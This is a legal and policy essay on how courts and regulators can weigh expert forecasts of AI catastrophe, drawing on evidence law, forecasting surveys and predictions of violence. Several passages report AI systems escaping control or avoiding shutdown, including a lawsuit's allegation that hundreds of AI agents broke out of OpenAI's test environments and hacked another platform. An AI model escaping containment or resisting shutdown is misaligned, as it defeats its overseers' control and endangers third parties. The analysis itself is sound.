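# How courts and regulators should weigh expert forecasts of unprecedented AI harms

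## The question and the legal terms it needs

Many specialists in artificial intelligence think that advanced AI could cause an unprecedented catastrophe, and some of them put a number on the chance. Courts and regulators now have to deal with these forecasts. On 12 November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco under California's law against unfair business practices. They want the court to freeze the companies' models, as AP reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks* (2026). Regulators face similar requests to write rules now against harms that experts expect, or merely fear, years from now. In both cases, a judge or regulator who usually has no training in the subject must decide how much weight to give an expert forecast, which is a specialist's statement, in numbers or in words, of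 how likely a future event is.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international expert survey of the evidence, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Malicious use covers cyberattacks and biological weapons. For example, a person with no laboratory training might follow an AI system's instructions to grow a dangerous virus. The gravest malfunction is loss of control, as when a system keeps copying itself to new computers after its operators try to switch it off. Systemic risk means disruption across a whole society, as would happen if firms replaced office workers much faster than those workers could find other jobs. None of these harms has happened on the scale that worries the forecasters, so there is no base rate, which is the frequency of an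 event among comparable past cases.

Forecasts of unprecedented AI harms are hard for courts to assess because legal tests of expert evidence developed around claims that can be checked. An engineer who testifies that a beam failed under a certain load can test another beam. There is no comparable test for a forecast that AI may cause a catastrophe before 2040. A catastrophe would support the forecast too late to help a judge, and reaching 2040 without one would hardly refute a forecaster who had put the chance at 5%.

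These forecasts can be partly checked. Early in 2026, the *Safety Report* judged that AI systems were not yet capable of causing a loss of control, and that the evidence could not settle when or how one might occur, as Computer Weekly reported. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the San Francisco plaintiffs allege that later that year, in July, hundreds of AI agents escaped their protected environments inside OpenAI, found routes to the open internet and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. If the plaintiffs can prove this, it is a precursor event, meaning a smaller incident that shows part of how the larger harm would happen. It does not establish the odds of a catastrophe.

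### What kind of number a forecast contains

A hypothetical forecast helps separate the legal issues. Suppose a panel of AI researchers and power engineers estimates a 5% chance that, within ten years, an AI system outside anyone's control will shut down a national electricity grid for a month. The panel gets this figure by multiplying three estimates: a 50% chance that someone builds a system able to do this, a 40% chance that such a system, if built, escapes its developer's control, and a 25% chance that, if it escapes, it brings down the grid (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05).

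How reliable is that 5%? The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), sorted probabilities by how well one can group similar cases. Every throw of a die is alike, so the odds follow from general principles. A fire insurer cannot calculate odds that way, but can count how many similar buildings burned. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither, because the decision is too unlike any past one. The manufacturer has to make an estimate and then estimate how far to trust it. Knight called chances that people can measure "risk" and those they cannot "uncertainty". Writers on regulation now use the term "deep uncertainty" when no one can give a well-founded probability. *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Farber, 2022) gives runaway AI and climate tipping points as examples.

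The grid forecast is in the same category as the factory. But Knight thought the difference between the categories was one of degree. Nothing is wholly unique, and anyone willing to accept a loose enough likeness can assemble a class of comparable cases. The law professor Matthew Tokson does this for human extinction in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). Tokson splits the forecast into the building of AI more capable than people, the failure to align it with human goals, and the extinction of the weaker species, and finds precedents for each part. Machines already beat people at chess and Go. AI systems have pursued the wrong goal, including one that was meant to sort data quickly but deleted it instead. Humans and invasive animals have wiped out other species. Tokson argues for estimating the probability of each part and multiplying the estimates.

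Splitting a forecast into steps helps, mainly because researchers can test some of them. The result is still an estimate rather than a measured risk, because someone has to choose which precedents count at every step. A sceptic who puts the three steps of the grid forecast at 20%, 20% and 10% gets a combined probability of 0.4%. A more worried colleague who puts them at 80%, 60% and 50% gets 24%, which is sixty times higher, though both have done the arithmetic correctly.

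Commentators disagree about whether the state should act on numbers like these. *AI Snake Oil*, a publication by computer scientists, argues that the state should not limit freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson replies that governments have acted on climate change and pandemics without exact odds, but grants that the uncertainty about AI is greater. Tokson's essay recommends "maximin", which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Howell's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (2024) objects that rules based on risk management cannot prevent harms that nobody can know beforehand. Howell prefers rules for particular uses and accepts that society will suffer some harm as it learns.

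Howell's objection is strong for harms that no one has thought of, but weaker for the grid forecast, where the harm is known and only reliable odds are missing. Tokson applies maximin only where the chance of catastrophe is more than trivial, so someone must still estimate that chance and decide whether 0.4% or 5% is trivial, even though maximin was supposed to make such estimates unnecessary. The precautionary principle, the rule that authorities may or must act against a serious risk before science has established it, raises the same problem.

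### Courts, regulators and five separate questions

A trial court settles a dispute in which one side claims that the other has broken a legal duty or is about to. Each side brings its evidence, and the judge or jury finds the facts. A regulator sets rules for the future, often for people who have done nothing wrong. Its staff can commission studies, take public comments, and amend the rule when the evidence changes. Forecasts fit more easily into rulemaking than into a trial. In a suit to halt AI development, the plaintiffs want a trial judge to do something close to a regulator's job with only the evidence the parties bring. It is not settled that anyone can sue before a disaster happens, and the lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* urged caution on the point.

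Between them, courts and regulators have five things to settle about the grid forecast:

1. Admissibility: may the judge or jury hear it at all?
2. Sufficiency: once admitted, is it enough to support a finding?
3. Standard of proof: how sure must the decision-maker be, and of what?
4. Judicial review: if an agency relied on the forecast, how closely will a court check the agency's work?
5. Measure: what does the forecast justify doing?

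A forecast can pass one of these tests and fail another, and much confused argument comes from treating the result of one as the result of another.

### Admissibility and sufficiency

The U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023) governs when US federal courts admit expert testimony. The San Francisco suit is in a state court, which has its own rules of evidence. Rule 702 dates from 1975, and rule-makers amended it in 2000 in response to the Supreme Court decision behind the Daubert test, the check on reliability that a federal judge makes before letting an expert testify. The side offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and applies those methods reliably to the case. It does not have to show at this stage that the expert is right. The committee notes printed with the rule quote an appeals court's remark that the reliability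 requirement is "lower than the merits standard of correctness."

The judge in the grid case would therefore ask how the panel arrived at its 40%, not whether the grid will fail. If the members can point only to their standing in the field, their forecast risks exclusion. The notes require more than an expert's word, and the more subjective and controversial the inquiry, the more likely a judge should be to exclude the testimony. If the members can point to a few hundred trials in which AI agents tried to break out of test environments, their case for admission is much stronger, at least for that step. The judge would still look for what the Supreme Court has called "too great an analytical gap" between data and opinion, and the gap between a test environment and a power grid is wide.

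The notes in the U.S. Code also preserve an old practice in which experts teach a jury general principles, such as how blood clots, without applying them to the case. A judge could therefore let the panel explain how an AI agent gets out of a confined environment but keep the 5% figure from the jury.

Courts consider whether evidence is sufficient after they decide whether it is admissible. The side with the burden of proof has offered sufficient evidence if all of it, taken together, would allow a reasonable person to find in that side's favour. Rule 702 also requires "sufficient facts or data", but that is a condition of admissibility and concerns whether the expert had enough to base an opinion on. Many judges used to leave that question to the jury, and the committee that amended the rule in 2023 called those rulings incorrect. The grid forecast could be admissible and still not be enough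 to prove a plaintiff's case. For example, it covers every developer in the world, so a plaintiff who sues only one of them needs further evidence that ties the danger to that company's conduct.

### The standard of proof, and what it applies to

The ordinary standard of proof in civil cases is "more likely than not", meaning a probability above 50%. In many cases, it is a mistake, and a common one, to conclude that a plaintiff relying on a 5% forecast must lose because 5% is below 50%.

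Immigration law has the clearest correction. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Immigration and Naturalization Service v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987), a Nicaraguan woman whose brother had been tortured and imprisoned for his politics sought two kinds of protection. One statute barred the government from deporting a person whose life or freedom "would be threatened", which the Court had already read to require that persecution be more likely than not. The other allowed asylum for anyone with a "well-founded fear" of persecution. The immigration judge applied the stricter test to both requests and refused both, and the appeals board agreed. The Supreme Court held that this was the wrong test for asylum, because a person can have a well-founded fear of something that has less than a 50% chance of happening. The Court gave the example of a country where the state kills every tenth man or sends him to a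 labour camp. A man who escapes from there has good reason to fear going back, even though his chance of being killed or sent to a camp is only one in ten.

The same logic appeared in regulation in the Benzene case of 1980. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the legal limit for benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one, and the Supreme Court threw out the new limit. Three of the justices wrote that OSHA had to show it was more likely than not that long exposure at the old limit posed a *significant risk* to health. They did not ask OSHA to show that any given worker would probably fall ill, and they said it need not wait for deaths. They wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water would plainly not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance that regularly breathing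 gasoline vapour would be fatal.

Let *r* be the chance of the harm and *s* the level at which the law treats a risk as significant. The three justices required the agency to be more than 50% sure that *r* is at least *s*, but they did not require *r* itself to be more than 50%. If *s* for a grid failure were 1%, the panel and the sceptic would be arguing over whether *r* is above or below 1%. Lawmakers can instead require the harm itself to be probable, as Congress did in the deportation statute, so the test depends on the wording of the particular law.

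The distinction applies readily to AI, but the risk is harder to prove. Both of the Court's examples rest on frequencies, one man in ten and one exposed person in a thousand. OSHA's consultant counted about 30,000 workers exposed to one part per million of benzene or more. If each faced odds of one in a thousand, about thirty would die, and the "risk" would be a fact about a population that researchers could in principle count. But the grid failure is a single event that will either happen or not. It is not obvious what fact would make "the chance is at least 1%" true, and the decision-maker is left with Knight's second estimate, of how far to trust the first. In practice, a finding of risk from AI will probably have to rely on present facts that witnesses can prove, such as what current systems can do, how often they have evaded their restraints, and which safeguards are missing. That may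 be why the San Francisco plaintiffs put the July incident in their first paragraph.

### Judicial review and the choice of measure

Suppose an agency adopts the panel's forecast and orders developers to take precautions, and a developer sues. The reviewing court will not estimate the risk itself. In the Benzene case, the same three justices said that courts must give an agency "some leeway" at the frontiers of scientific knowledge, and that the agency may lean towards overprotection so long as reputable scientific thought supports its assumptions. The benzene limit failed because OSHA never made a finding about the risk at ten parts per million. It had instead presumed that no level of exposure to a carcinogen is safe unless industry proves otherwise. Under a similar statute, an agency that simply presumed every advanced AI model to be dangerous would face the same objection. If the agency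 explained why it believed the panel's 5% over the sceptic's 0.4%, it would have a fair chance of winning, even if the judges privately sided with the sceptic.

A regulator must still choose a measure, and a forecast alone is not enough to make that choice. Justice Powell agreed that the benzene limit was invalid, and he would also have required OSHA to show that the limit's costs were not wholly disproportionate to its benefits. Each measure has its own action threshold, the lowest probability of harm at which it is worth its cost. A 5% chance of losing the power grid might easily justify making power companies keep manual controls but not halting AI development.

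Some measures also improve the forecast. The three justices pointed out that OSHA could set a moderate limit and require air monitoring and medical tests below it. These would continually check the agency's assumptions and give it grounds to tighten the limit later. Requiring developers to report every escape from a test environment would work similarly. It would cost little whether the true chance is 5% or 0.4%, and after some years the panel could use the record of actual escapes to revise its 40% estimate.

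## What experts have forecast about AI catastrophe, and how far the forecasts have been tested

Researchers have been collecting forecasts of AI catastrophe for years. Many of the same forecasters also made shorter-range predictions, and the dates for some of those have now passed.

### The tournament and the survey

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to forecast better, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants specialised in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The others were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments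 that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

In the final forecasts, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, about an eighth as much. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. All of these forecasts predate ChatGPT, and they are useful now mainly because they are old enough to check against events.

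Months of argument had not brought the two groups together, so the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed sharply. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried participants, all specialists, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would have an answer by 2030 and might change someone's mind, such as whether independent testers would find an AI system able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The participants estimated that answering one of the best questions would narrow the gap by about one percentage point. This gives judges reason to doubt that cross-examination will reveal which expert is wrong.

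For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the small research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One version of the questionnaire asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered this question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

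Other researchers in the survey were asked a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. Their median answer was 10%, higher than the median for the broader question. This is inconsistent, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome and cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. The inconsistency is in the group's answers, not any individual's, since different people saw different versions. The wording also affected timelines. Researchers gave even odds that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when asked about automating every *occupation*, they gave even odds only by 2116.

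The general public's estimates are even easier to sway. In a survey alongside the tournament, the public's median estimate of the risk of human extinction was 5% in one format and about one in 15 million in another, which asked for odds and gave different example probabilities. An expert's number is therefore hard to interpret without the exact question, and a lawyer who commissions a survey can change the answer by rewording the question.

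Survey results also depend on who answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about how far the field can go. Critics of the extinction figures suspect the opposite bias, that worried people are more likely to reply. Only about 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted did so. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its methods. The survey did at least approach a defined population. The organisers of a Harvard event on AI risk put a similar question to their audience, and the median answer was about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. The organisers thought self-selection was one likely reason.

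### The newer panel

The institute now also runs a standing panel of experts, which it surveys monthly, as described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025). The panel is broader than the tournament's group of AI experts. The 277 experts who answered LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks.

In May and June 2026, the panel forecast the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that killed over a tenth of humanity within five years, the same scale as in the tournament's second question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians for a slow scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic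 Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the medians without either assumption, as well as September 2026 forecasts by four leading AI models.

| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

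The experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 5%, well below the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave for the same kind of event in 2022. The newer panel includes many economists and policy staff, so the lower figure may not mean that experts have become less worried. The gap between the scenarios is more informative. Experts think a catastrophe by 2050 or 2100 is about five times as likely if AI progress is rapid as if it is slow, so any forecast of harm depends in good part on how fast the forecaster expects AI to progress.

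The AI models' forecasts deserve some attention because in July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark of ordinary forecasting questions. But *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) points out that researchers do not yet know how far this success carries over to less conventional questions. The four models' forecasts for 2050 also vary, from 1.5% to 7.5%. And because the models learned from human writing, which includes earlier forecasts of AI catastrophe, a court should not treat their forecasts as independent evidence.

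The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance. The median superforecaster gave it 70%, although the superforecasters were less worried than the experts about extinction. Both groups thought that if such an event happens, there is a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. For the experts, that implies a roughly 15% chance of such an event by 2031.

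Another group of experts sounded much more alarmed. In late 2025, 272 specialists took part in a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions, see one another's answers, and answer again. The University of Queensland (2026) reports that they rated 18 of 24 AI risks as more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic within five years if no one acts to reduce them. "Catastrophic" covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. The risks overlap, so the study does not imply a figure that high, but its results are still hard to reconcile with 15%.

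Part of the difference comes from the definitions, since the Delphi list included slow harms such as inequality and unemployment, which might never produce a single "event". The format may also matter, because psychologists have found that people tend to assign a higher total probability to a danger when they judge its parts one by one. A regulator who cites the Delphi study for "more than 10%" and a company that cites the panel for "0.3%" are both quoting real expert forecasts, but of different things.

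### How the forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. None was about extinction, but several were about AI, and both superforecasters and domain experts did badly on those. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Three other questions were about scores on standard AI tests. Experts gave the actual scores a 21.4% chance on MATH (competition problems), 25% on MMLU (general knowledge) and 43.5% on QuALITY (reading comprehension), while superforecasters gave them 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% respectively.

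The experts were less wrong on all four questions. Dividing the probability they gave each result by the superforecasters' probability, then multiplying the four ratios, gives 2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7, or about 65. Someone who began with equal trust in the two groups should now favour the experts by 65 to 1 on the pace of AI only if the questions were independent. One burst of progress lay behind all four results, so the experts' real advantage is much smaller. It also applies only to this subject. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups performed about equally well across all 38 questions.

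The participants overestimated progress in some fields, so they were not simply slow to believe in new technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable power to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air.

The tournament's median forecast was far more accurate than the typical individual's, so a court should trust the median of a panel of experts more than the number given by one eminent witness. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. That rule scored well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Someone who always predicts that nothing terrible will happen can build an excellent record in the same way, but that record is very little evidence that they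 would foresee the first terrible event.

Newer evidence also suggests that experts underestimate how fast AI is improving. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. A model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

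Forecasters have made even larger errors about mathematics. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a long-unsolved problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd, who sits on the panel and had argued early for fast progress, had given this only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Forecasters did better on the economy. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd notes that there has been none.

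This record shows that experts have mostly underestimated what AI can do, which undercuts the common complaint that those who warn about AI exaggerate its capabilities. But a forecast of catastrophe also depends on an estimate of what very capable systems would do and whether anyone could stop them, and no forecast that has resolved so far tests that estimate directly.

So far, accuracy on the short-term questions does not show whom to believe about extinction. The institute found that the correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their views on the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The best forecasters in the tournament had no distinctive view about extinction that a court could adopt. More of the questions resolve in 2030.

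### Why nobody can check 3% against 0.38%

Suppose a judge wants to know whether the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38% is closer to the truth. The judge starts with no preference and wants odds of 20 to 1 before choosing, which would require observing comparable cases. Each case that passes without an extinction slightly favors the superforecasters, who gave that outcome a probability of 0.9962, over the experts, who gave it 0.97. The ratio of those probabilities is about 1.027, so a single safe case moves the odds from 1 to 1 to only 1.027 to 1. If the cases are independent, their ratios multiply, and it takes about 112 safe cases to reach 20 to 1, because 1.027^112 is about 20.

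If two surveyors put the yearly chance of a serious fire in a certain type of warehouse at 3% and 0.38%, a fire insurer can easily test their estimates by watching 112 such warehouses for a year. For extinction forecasts, a single case is a whole civilisation that develops advanced AI and either reaches 2100 or does not. We have only one such case, and it is unfinished. Counting each year separately does not help, because all the safe years together make up one safe case. If humanity reaches 2100 unharmed, a court that began with even odds between extinction forecasts of 3% and 0.38% would have moved only to 1.027 to 1 in favour of the lower one.

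Extinction would be much stronger evidence in the other direction, favouring the experts by 3/0.38, or about 8 to 1, but no one would survive to use it.

The example assumes that the judge learns only whether the catastrophe happened. Precursor events can also be informative, just as an investigator can learn more from a fire that a sprinkler put out than from another year without fires. The two sides should say beforehand how much each kind of precursor would change their estimates. The adversarial collaboration tried to get such commitments, and the participants expected little change by 2030.

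### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability. A forecaster can take it from the frequency of similar past events, as car insurers do, or derive it from an accepted theory, as astronomers do when they calculate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. If neither is possible, only personal judgement remains, and that deserves trust when the forecaster has a good record on similar questions. They argue that extinction by AI has no suitable class of past events and no agreed theory, and that forecasters have no record on similar questions. The economist Harford (2026) is blunter in *The problem with P(doom)*, suggesting that people who cannot keep track of all the considerations just make up a number.

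Tokson replies that each step has its own precedents among past events, but that leaves the problem of choosing among them. A better reply is that forecasters can calculate a frequency from smaller AI disasters. If the panel is right about events that kill 50 people or cost $100 billion, some will probably have happened by 2050. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that going from 50 deaths to 800 million would still mean extrapolating far beyond the data.

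Researchers can measure whether an AI system evades its restraints in a test, but they have no agreed theory of what follows from the result. If they had one, the worried and sceptical forecasters would have found it much easier to name an observation that would bring their views closer together.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about the forecasters' record needs an update, because there is now a record on AI progress and it somewhat favours the experts. That record does not cover small probabilities of disaster, however, and Narayanan and Kapoor explain why tournaments are bad at testing those. The Brier score, a common way to mark forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. If no extinction occurs, a 3% forecast scores 0.0009 and a 0.38% forecast about 0.00001. By comparison, the experts' 8.6%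 forecast on the Olympiad question scored 0.84. A forecaster could therefore overstate every tiny risk eightfold and still finish near the top of a tournament's rankings.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) acknowledges that nobody has an objective probability of AI doom, but argues that subjective estimates are still important for setting priorities, especially when some of the people who built the technology are worried. It lists individual estimates from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy), with company leaders such as Dario Amodei in between. A range that wide is of little use to a regulator who wants a number. The medians from the surveys and the tournament span a narrower but still wide range, from about 0.4% to 10%, and they do not all describe the same event.

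Waiting for better estimates is also risky. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Even if that figure is wrong, the answers may still come too late to act on. A government that does nothing until the evidence is conclusive is betting that the risk is small enough to leave alone in the meantime.

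Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should treat 3% as a measurement. An agency that multiplied it by eight billion lives and compared the result with the cost of a rule would be making a guess look like an accounting figure. The forecasts can still be useful. If a measure is worth its cost at 0.38%, it is also worth it at 3%, so the agency need not settle the dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. Costly measures that are justified at 3% but not at 0.38% are harder to judge, because the decision depends on a difference that no one can check.

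### Giving more weight to experts who pass a test

Courts and agencies often give experts' opinions roughly equal weight, or defer to the most eminent. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked on risk at Delft University of Technology, developed an alternative called the classical model, described in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). It is a form of structured expert elicitation, a fixed procedure for collecting and combining experts' probability judgments. Volcanologists used it during the eruptions on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, when officials had to decide whom to evacuate.

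The analyst first gives the experts test questions from their own field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives three values, which the expert thinks the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four bins. Over many questions, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers should fall into these bins if the expert is well calibrated.

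The analyst then works out how surprising the expert's results would be if the expert were well calibrated. The mismatch is *I* = Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*), summed over the four bins, where *s* is the share of true answers that fell in each bin and *p* is the share that should have. With *N* questions, the analyst compares 2*NI* with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom to get a score between 0 and 1. If an expert answers 20 questions and five true answers fall in each bin, half of them are outside ranges that should have contained 90%. *I* is then 0.51, 2*NI* is about 20, and the score is about 0.0001. An expert with one, nine, nine and one true answers in the four bins scores 1.

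Scoring calibration alone would reward experts who give uselessly wide ranges, so the model also scores how narrow the ranges are. It multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, and gives no weight to anyone whose calibration falls below a cutoff. The analyst then uses these weights, which don't depend on fame or seniority, to average the experts' answers to the questions that matter.

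For AI, the method would work best on near-term quantities. An analyst could ask the grid panel how many escapes from test environments developers will log next quarter, or how long the next utility hit by a cyberattack will take to restore service, and compare the answers with events a few months later. Members whose answers were badly overconfident would lose their influence over the panel's estimates for each step of its forecast. The other side in a lawsuit could inspect the questions, answers and scores, but it can't inspect an expert's assurance of long experience in the same way.

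The classical model assumes that experts who do well on test questions will also do well on the real ones. The tournament is the closest thing to a trial of that assumption for extinction forecasts. Its accurate and inaccurate forecasters gave much the same range of forecasts for the end of the century, so giving the accurate ones more weight would have done little to settle the choice between 3% and 0.38%.

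## Barefoot v. Estelle and the Daubert test: predictions of future violence

American courts have admitted forecasts from experts with a poor record, even in death penalty cases. In November 1978, a jury in Bell County, Texas, convicted Thomas Barefoot of murdering a police officer. Before Barefoot could be sentenced to death, the jurors had to find beyond a reasonable doubt that there was "a probability" of further violent crimes that would make him a continuing threat to society. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the prosecution called two psychiatrists, John Holbrook and James Grigson, who had never examined Barefoot. Each heard a long hypothetical description of a man with Barefoot's history and predicted more violence. Grigson put the chance at "one hundred percent and absolute", and the jury took an hour to make the required finding.

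The American Psychiatric Association told the Supreme Court that psychiatrists' long-term predictions of violence are wrong about two times in three. The majority did not dispute the figure, but it allowed the testimony. Justice White wrote that excluding psychiatrists would be "somewhat like asking us to disinvent the wheel", since judges and parole boards predict behaviour every day. He saw little sense in barring psychiatrists from offering a view if jurors could predict dangerousness unaided. He added that nobody claimed psychiatrists were always wrong, "only most of the time", and that cross-examination and opposing witnesses could expose their errors.

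Little in the trial supports that confidence. When Barefoot's lawyer asked about the unfavourable studies, Holbrook disagreed with them and Grigson dismissed them as the view of a small minority. The defence called no expert, and Texas allowed poor defendants only $500 for investigation and experts together. Justice Blackmun, dissenting, warned that jurors tend to accept scientific testimony uncritically. He added that a layperson with the right statistics could predict violence at least as well as a psychiatrist.

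Psychiatrists' predictions of violence can be useful even if they are "wrong two times in three", meaning that about a third of the people they called dangerous went on to be violent. If only one in twenty comparable people is violent, such a warning is informative, and one in three might well count as "a probability" under the Texas statute. Grigson's figure of 100% was indefensible. Barefoot's own chance of future violence may also have been below one in three, because that figure came from mentally ill people with a violent past, and his four earlier convictions were all for non-violent offences.

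### What the prisoners did afterwards

Predictions of violence can be checked if someone keeps records. *Deadly Speculation* (2004), by the Texas Defender Service, a non-profit that represents death row prisoners, covers 155 people whom Texas juries sentenced to death after a prosecution expert called them dangerous. Eight, about 5%, had committed an assault in prison that caused an injury needing more than first aid. Thirty-one had no disciplinary violations. The others had committed lesser violations, some as minor as possessing cookies or jalapeños. None had killed again. The report concludes that the experts were wrong 95% of the time.

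That figure probably overstates the experts' error. Texas had executed 67 of the prisoners after an average of 12 years, and 40 more were still on death row, where they had fewer chances to hurt anyone. The experts had also predicted danger to society in general, and only a handful of the 155 were ever released.

Better evidence comes from prisoners who left death row alive. Cunningham, Sorensen and colleagues (2011) followed 111 people whose Texas death sentences had been lifted and who then spent an average of more than eight years among ordinary prisoners. During that time, 4.5% committed a serious assault, compared with 3.6% while on death row. But *Gazing into the Crystal Ball*, a study of Texas prisoners with commuted death sentences, found that two of them murdered again, one in prison and one outside.

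Longer prison sentences also leave more time for violence. The Texas Defender Service cites a projection, based on the records of more than 6,000 Texas murderers, that over 83% would commit no serious assault in forty years in prison, which leaves up to 17% who would. Sorensen and Pilgrim's *Actuarial Risk Assessment of Violence Posed by Capital Murder Defendants* (2000), the source of the projection, also identified six facts that help predict who will commit one, including age, gang membership and an earlier prison term.

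An expert who said 100% for each of the 155 prisoners would have an average Brier score of 0.95 on serious assaults, while one who looked up the base rate and said 5% for each would have scored 0.05. No one required the experts to look up the base rate. In 1988, according to the Texas Defender Service, a Dallas prosecutor sent Grigson a report showing that several prisoners Grigson had predicted would be violent were causing no trouble, and asked him to keep it confidential. Grigson kept making the same predictions.

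### Daubert and the case of Billie Wayne Coble

The Barefoot majority decided only that the Constitution does not forbid such testimony. Rules of evidence can be stricter, and they became so ten years later in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a suit over birth defects that two families blamed on an anti-nausea drug. There the Supreme Court set out the Daubert test and suggested five things for a judge to consider: whether the claim can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method gives wrong answers, whether standards control the method's use, and whether the relevant specialists accept it. Many states, including Texas, have adopted similar tests.

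In 2008, a second jury had to decide whether to sentence Billie Wayne Coble to death for murdering his wife's parents and brother. He had spent eighteen years on death row without a disciplinary report, but Richard Coons, a psychiatrist, testified that he was still dangerous. According to the 2010 opinion of Texas's highest criminal court, Coons used six factors of his own, such as a person's conscience and attitude to violence, and knew of no book or article that used them. He had lost his notes of his interview with Coble in a flood, and he had never checked whether any of his earlier predictions had come true.

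The Texas judges held that the trial court should have excluded this testimony because nothing but Coons's own word connected his method to the science of psychiatry. They pointed to evidence he could have consulted, including a study of 188 murderers who no longer faced execution after a 1972 Supreme Court ruling and were later paroled. Over an average of about five years outside prison, six committed violent offences and one killed again.

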